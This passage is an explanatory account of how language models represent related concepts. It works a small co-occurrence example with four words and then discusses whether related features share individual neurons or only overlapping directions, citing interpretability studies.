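A small example shows how co-occurrence could have this effect. Let the words be "cat", "dog", "oak" and "elm", and give each pair a similarity based on how often they occur together: 0.5 for two animals or two trees, 0.1 for an animal and a tree, and 1 for a word with itself. The patterns of variation, with their strengths, are then:

| Pattern | Cat | Dog | Oak | Elm | Strength |
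|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | + | + | + | + | 1.7 |
| Animals against trees | + | + | − | − | 1.3 |
| Cat against dog | + | − | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Oak against elm | 0 | 0 | + | − | 0.5 |

A linear network with two neurons would keep the first two patterns. "Cat" and "dog" would then share one direction, and "oak" and "elm" would share another at right angles to it. With four neurons, the network could keep all the patterns and make all four words orthogonal. In this example, whether related words overlap depends on how many patterns the network has room to keep.

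Park and colleagues' method is also limited to the layer that produces a language model's output and to concepts that correspond to a single token, as *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out. That paper proposes a way to study intermediate layers and names made of several tokens, so that researchers can test, for example, how a model represents Babe Ruth as a baseball player.

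### Similar directions and shared neurons

Most of this evidence concerns the directions of features across a whole layer, so it does not show that related concepts share individual neurons in any noticeable way. Two directions can have an overlap of 0.8 because one neuron responds strongly to both features, or because 1,000 neurons each contribute 0.0008, in which case no single neuron stands out.

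In Prieto and colleagues' autoencoders, which concepts each neuron responds to is arbitrary. The compressed layer has no activation function, so rotating all the directions together and adjusting the readout to match leaves the network's output unchanged. One rotation might produce a neuron that responds to most winter months, and another a neuron that responds to January and several unrelated words, but the months would form the same circle in both cases. Elhage and colleagues point out that an activation function removes this freedom because it acts on each neuron separately. In their toy networks with an activation function on these neurons, many neurons each represented a single feature.

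To find out whether related concepts share neurons in a language model, researchers would have to measure how strongly each neuron responds to each feature, then compare related pairs of features with equally common unrelated pairs. The effect could be easy to miss in any one neuron, as it was in De Falco and colleagues' recordings from patients.
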